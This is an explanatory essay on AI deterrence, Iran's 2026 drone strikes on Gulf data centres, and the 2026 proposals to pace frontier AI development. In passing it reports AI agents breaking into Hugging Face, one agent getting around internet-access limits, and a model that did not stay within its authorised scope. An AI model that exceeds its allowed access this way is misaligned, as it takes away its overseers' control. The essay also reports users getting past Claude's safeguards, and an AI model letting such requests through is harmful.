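Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and puts a rough probability on each. China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 percent). If so, it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months (60 percent). If it did, the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these gives:

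0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney therefore gives MAIM about a one in four chance of slowing AI development by six months or more. The probabilities behind this figure are one researcher's judgement, and small changes to them would alter the result considerably. It would be 51 percent if each claim were given 80 percent, and 12.5 percent if each were given 50 percent.

China first has to notice the danger in time. A sudden advance in algorithms might leave no visible trace, and many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Delaney replies that even very fast progress would probably take months or years, and that American laboratories are too poorly secured to keep it secret from Chinese intelligence.

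It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a developer can add compute a little at a time, so no single step seems worth a war. Delaney answers that an unclear threshold can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, yet it holds back somewhat. Small attacks can also warn of larger ones. Iran's experience is less reassuring. It had been enriching uranium to 60 percent for four years when Israel attacked in June 2025, and it could hardly have known the attack would come then.

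The danger of escalation applies mostly to physical strikes. Data centres support the economy and the armed forces, so the United States might treat an attack on them as the start of a war. Delaney thinks China might accept that risk because governments will do almost anything to preserve their sovereignty. Secret sabotage is more believable. Stuxnet did not start a war, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the attack delayed its nuclear programme by two years at most.

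MAIM also conflicts with protecting model weights from theft. It works best if rivals can spy on and sabotage each other's laboratories, so Delaney notes that its supporters might not want laboratories to reach RAND's highest level of security. But North Korean hackers such as Jade Sleet could use the same weaknesses to steal a model, and it would be hard for a laboratory to keep them out while remaining open to Chinese intelligence.

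### A nuclear-armed North Korea

MAIM would work poorly against North Korea because the country has so little to sabotage. A rival could cripple a training cluster of 146,000 chips, but a hacking group can run an open model on 16 chips in an ordinary building and keep copies of the model elsewhere. Iranian officials say the national platform's software survived the April strike on Sharif University, which, if true, shows the limits of such attacks.

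Bombing a North Korean data centre would also be extremely dangerous. North Korea might take it for the start of an attack on its leaders and carry out the automatic nuclear strike that its 2022 law provides for. To accept that risk, a government would have to believe that the AI inside was more dangerous than a nuclear war. A superintelligence might be, but North Korea is unlikely to build anything that dangerous.

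North Korea could still be deterred. It has avoided another full-scale war with the South since 1953, and a threat to the regime's survival would probably still influence it. But it would be hard to find a North Korean AI project large enough to justify such a threat and visible enough for others to monitor. Denying North Korea chips and stolen model weights suits its situation much better and carries less risk of war.

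North Korea could also carry out sabotage itself. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI because Russia cannot compete, and the same is true of North Korea. Its hackers might be able to disrupt a training run. Its missiles could probably reach data centres in the United States, but using them to delay an AI project would risk North Korea's own destruction.

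### Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres

Iran has already attacked a leading country's data centres. On 1 March 2026 its drones hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A drone strike also damaged a third facility in Bahrain. AWS said that strike landed close to the building, but early news reports, including one by Kahn (2026) in Fortune, often counted it as a direct hit.

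AWS and Iran both confirmed the main facts in the reports. AWS described structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Iran said it had targeted Amazon's cloud. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in AWS's Emirati region and disrupted banking and payments.

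*Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) describes another strike in Bahrain around the beginning of April, a day after the Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies. Iranian state media later claimed that Iran had "destroyed" the Bahrain site. AWS has not used that word, but in September it said it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved their work to other regions, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

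Jarnecki and Sylvia, in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, think it highly likely that Iran chose the Emirati sites deliberately. They suggest that it wanted to discourage foreign investment in the Gulf, disrupt daily life and perhaps hinder its enemies' military computing. AWS hosts the Maven targeting system, but Iran probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces used these sites. There is no public evidence that the strikes interrupted Maven, and the American bombing continued for another five weeks.

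The strikes therefore show that a much weaker state can wreck commercial data centres within range of its drones. But most of the large training clusters are in the United States, far beyond the range of Iran's missiles, so the strikes are not evidence that Iran can threaten the core of American AI. They are also weak evidence about whether MAIM works as a deterrent, because Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun and no AI developer slowed down in response.

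The threat would be more serious if frontier training moved to the Gulf. The Emirates are building a data centre project due to reach 5 gigawatts. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is to use 1 gigawatt, about four times the peak power a cluster for a model like Grok 4 would need. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the Emirates now expect to spread the project over several sites and may put some of it underground.

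The UAE is likely to redesign its AI mega-campus, according to anonymous sources cited by Reuters, but work on the first phase is expected to continue, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026), which relies on the Reuters report, goes too far in presenting this as an Iranian victory. The project also shows signs of commercial trouble. OpenAI was supposed to take a fifth of the capacity but had signed no lease by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, though it is unclear how much the war contributed to that.

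Iran has at least made AI infrastructure in the Gulf more expensive to build and defend. But the Emirates are responding with dispersed and hardened sites, which Hendrycks and colleagues hoped states would avoid. If other countries do the same, their data centres will be harder to destroy, and inspectors will have more trouble finding out what they are used for.

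## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development and the objection from rivals

Several 2026 proposals would slow AI development by agreement, so that states would not have to sabotage each other's projects. Most came from people at the leading AI companies, who had China in mind as the rival. How well each proposal would work against North Korea and Iran depends on what it requires of them and whether anyone could detect their violations.

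### The July letter and the September essay

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request for an international effort to make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Amodei also signed.

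OpenAI supported the letter as a company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces OpenAI's statement that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. The objection about rivals has little force against a request for tools, since building them slows nobody down. Good tools would also weaken the objection, because a government that can see whether a rival has slowed can make its own restraint conditional on the rival's.

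On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown. In January he had written that even a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. *We Must Pace the Frontier* attributes his change of position to the Hugging Face attack and to AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, though he does not want companies to stop training.

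His plan begins with outside evaluators at every frontier company. Anthropic has promised its own evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and much the same access as its internal risk teams. According to HK01's *AI進化太快恐失控！Anthropic倡減速 OpenAI為安全同意踩煞車*, they can publish findings that embarrass the company, and Anthropic can demand cuts to those findings only for a few reasons, such as national security.

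Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on checkpoints. If a model could break out of most common test environments, for example, its developer would have to show that it had practically no tendency to do so before going further. Competitors would need an antitrust exemption to make such an agreement. Governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states, at four levels of ambition:

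1. a ban on narrow dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons
2. common tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before a model's release
3. a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with less and less human work
4. a global slowdown or even a pause

Amodei compares the speed limit to SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles without abolishing them. He considers a global pause "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

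### Slowing down while keeping the lead

Amodei worries most that the United States would sharply limit its AI in the belief that China would do the same, and that China would break its promise. He thinks China could then come to dominate the world, according to an AFP report published by Zaobao as *Anthropic吁AI公司放缓开发 OpenAI与马斯克赞同*.

He therefore wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", as TechRadar quotes him. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports doing this by limiting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, strengthening protection against model theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation. HK01 adds that he hopes to widen the lead over the next three to five years. Chinese models trail by seven months, less than the year or two he wants for safety, so he would need either a longer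 lead or China's cooperation.

The New Indian Express column uses the race model of Roussel and colleagues to criticise this plan as a case of "Subversion", in which the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing. According to the column, this outcome ends in the model when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Yet Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The column is right that chip controls will not make China want to stop, but they can make a pause safer for the leader, because in the same model a follower far enough behind has almost no chance of overtaking.

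### Answers from Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected the idea within three days, calling fear of AI a "hoax". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter". A government that believes this has little reason to accept any agreement that might let China get ahead.

The administration has accepted some voluntary measures. In early August it set up a system for evaluating new models before release, but AGI's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that many doubt it will work, because Trump opposes anything that slows American AI. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

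Beijing treated the plan as containment. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also says Xi Jinping called the plan a "Cold War playbook", but this attribution is unconfirmed.

A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu was more sympathetic and accepted Amodei's reasons for concern, but it described the speed limit and the containment of China as parts of the same package. It also suggested that Anthropic, which was about to go public, wanted a flattering explanation for slower growth.

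The Chinese complaint has some merit. The Soviet Union could accept SALT partly because it had roughly caught up with the United States in missiles, so the limits did not leave it permanently behind. China would be agreeing to slow down while seven months behind, as the United States tried to widen the gap. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci adds that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger", and suggests starting from what both countries stand to lose.

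After Trump and Xi met in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported, and the next exchange was due by November. The reporting channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. But it does not limit what either country can train, and it would not help if the agents belonged to North Korean hackers.

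### What OpenAI and Anthropic did alone

Both companies paused some of their work in 2026. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) details the August pauses. Later in September, OpenAI paused more work after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported.

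Anthropic described its summer measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In November it also announced that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it is delaying the first stage of training its next model (Parekh, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, 2026).

| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks in summer |
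| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | From late September, with no end date given |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks in summer |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

The summer pauses did not visibly help rivals. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1. The autumn measures set OpenAI back more. It shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

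The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came close behind in November, but it matched a score that the closed model had reached around 1 September, so the autumn pauses cannot explain how quickly it caught up. At most, the pauses reduced the number of new American models that Kimi had to compete with when it came out.

Pauses this short and partial are weak evidence about a long national slowdown. If China kept going at full speed, a six-week delay by every American company would cut the American lead by about a fifth. A delay by Anthropic alone might not reduce it at all, because OpenAI and Google can continue. A company that slows down alone mainly risks its own position, and even that risk may be modest. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the November measures.

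### A pause that depends on China

The laboratories' pauses were unilateral, since neither company made its pause depend on what a rival did. Restraint can also be conditional, when one side slows down but reserves the right to speed up if the other does not follow, or joint, when both accept the same limits.

In his November sequel, Amodei proposed American legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The law would set a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. He still wants to coordinate with China while keeping the export controls, but the legislation would bind only American companies.

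Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is far too little. His group, the AI Futures Project, publishes AI forecasts and policy plans. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take a slowdown of many years, much longer than the American lead, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough.

He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, which would also show Beijing that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the related complaint that Amodei asserts, but does not really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

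Lifland's plan begins with a unilateral pause but depends on China's response. If the United States paused, China might catch up in 7 to 14 months, so negotiators would have little more than a year at best. Nuclear talks have often taken longer. Still, without first giving up the race, the United States could find out whether China was willing to slow down. North Korea and Iran could not catch up in that time, so they are no reason to reject the plan.

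A national ban would be riskier. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning artificial superintelligence, with violations punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty." Long Yue's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发* reports that Amodei opposes the bill because it would give up AI's benefits. For those who raise the objection from rivals, the bigger problem is that American law cannot stop a Chinese laboratory.

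### What each measure needs from North Korea and Iran

North Korea and Iran matter much more to some of these measures than to others. The entries on detection and enforcement below are inferences from how each measure would work.

| Measure | Must North Korea and Iran sign? | Who could detect a violation | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | No | The evaluators | National regulators, given a law |
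| Ban on AI-assisted biological weapons | Yes | AI companies, but only on their own services | The UN Security Council, or states using sanctions |
| Tests before release | No, but China must | National testing bodies | Each government over its own companies |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Not yet | Evaluators inside the laboratories | The United States and China |
| Global slowdown or pause | Eventually | Whoever tracks chips and data centres | The major powers |

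The ban on biological weapons looks the easiest to agree on but would do the least to restrain North Korea and Iran. Both already belong to the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, but it has no inspectors. If North Korea were willing to break that treaty, a further promise about AI would be unlikely to stop it, and its use of offline models would leave little trace.

AI companies can see what happens on their own services. According to Ynet, Anthropic reported in September that accounts linked to Iran had used Claude to track American ships and to build a tool that gathered information on hundreds of Israelis and Jews abroad. Anthropic also described five cases in which Claude had helped with research that could contribute to biological weapons. It closed the accounts but admitted that some of the requests had got past its safeguards.

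Testing models before release could do more, even if North Korea and Iran signed nothing. Both depend on models that others publish, and the best of these are mostly Chinese. If China and the United States agreed to withhold the weights of any model that failed a test for hacking or biological risks, North Korea and Iran would have to wait longer for models with those dangerous abilities. Agreeing to test would not be enough alone. Z.ai spent two weeks on safety work before publishing GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's researchers still removed its safeguards.

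The speed limit is harder to verify. According to the New Indian Express column, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because outsiders could not reliably detect them. Satellites could count the missiles that SALT limited, but they cannot measure how fast AI is improving itself.

A legal waiting period would be easier to check, since an evaluator would mainly need to know when a model was ready and when the company first used it in research. But the evaluator has to be inside the company, and nobody has proposed a way to place one in North Korea. Chinese laboratories have not agreed to admit evaluators either.

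Evaluators also need someone to act on what they find. Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the bank supervisors Amodei takes as his model are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. If Anthropic breaks a voluntary promise, it may be embarrassed, but nobody can fine it.

### Whether the United States and China would be enough

Many people would accept an agreement between just the two leading countries, the United States and China. Neither North Korea nor Iran can train a frontier model, and both need chips that come from a handful of factories. On this view, the United States and China could limit their own developers and control the chips, leaving countries outside the agreement with little means of building advanced AI.

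*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips, postponing superintelligence for decades if necessary. The treaty would take effect in stages. The paper acknowledges that it would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and sees some risk that it could strengthen authoritarian rule, though less than on the present course.

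Smuggling would be less of a problem under such an agreement than it is now, because a Chinese government that wanted to comply could close the largest market for smuggled chips. But the chips already in China would remain. If China holds smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, less than half a percent of them would supply the 2,900-chip cluster that might match Grok 4 between 2027 and 2029.

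Cheaper training is therefore the more serious objection. As training became cheaper, the coalition would have to keep lowering its limits and finding ever smaller clusters, or limit research as well. Both governments would have to enforce research limits at home, and those limits would be unpopular and hard to check.

Published weights are the easiest way around the chip controls, so an agreement would also have to stop companies from publishing stronger models. According to Willison, Amodei has asked for a crackdown on large-scale distillation but says Anthropic has never advocated banning open-weight models. Amodei's proposed tests could stop companies from publishing some dangerous weights, but China would have to apply the tests to its own companies.

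These objections mostly concern a weak state that becomes dangerous later. They do not show that North Korea or Iran could overtake the United States and China if the two slowed down together. A US-China agreement could therefore prevent a race to build the most advanced AI and leave hacking and biological weapons to other measures.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes giving the authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a body that has legitimacy beyond any one bloc and works with the United Nations. Iran has asked for something similar. Such a body might persuade more countries to accept inspections, but it could also let a holdout's allies block enforcement. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, so 11 governments had to set up their own monitoring team.

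### Whether North Korea would join a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that North Korea would want a ban on superintelligence if its rulers understood the danger. The country's response to COVID-19 offers some support. North Korea closed its borders in January 2020, before most other countries, and kept them almost entirely shut for more than three years. Its trade with China, its main partner, fell by about four-fifths in 2020. No treaty required the closure, and the rulers accepted severe economic damage because they believed the virus threatened them.

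But North Korea's rulers could see the virus spreading in China and had nothing to gain by letting it in. AI already brings the country money and better weapons, and Kim Jong Un has not seen a superintelligence destroy a country. His party's decision to use AI in every military service suggests that he sees it mainly as a source of power. He could change his mind, especially if China did first and pressed him to follow.

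North Korea might also sign without believing in the danger. It cannot build a superintelligence, so it would give up almost nothing by promising not to, and it might get fuel or sanctions relief in return. Its record suggests that it would keep such a promise only while it benefited. Kim announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests in April 2018, during his talks with Trump, and resumed the long-range missile tests in 2022, after the talks had failed. The real test of North Korea's intentions would be whether it was willing to admit inspectors.

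*If Anyone Builds It* relies on a coalition of powers, such as the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to threaten force against any state that refuses to join. The page cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent.

That strike shows that states will use force against a programme they fear, but it is a poor guide to North Korea. Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas North Korea could respond with nuclear missiles. Inspectors also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the attack. China would have to support military action against its own ally, but it is also North Korea's main trading partner and could stop chips from crossing the border. If Beijing believed that a North Korean superintelligence would kill everyone, it could probably prevent one long before military action became necessary.
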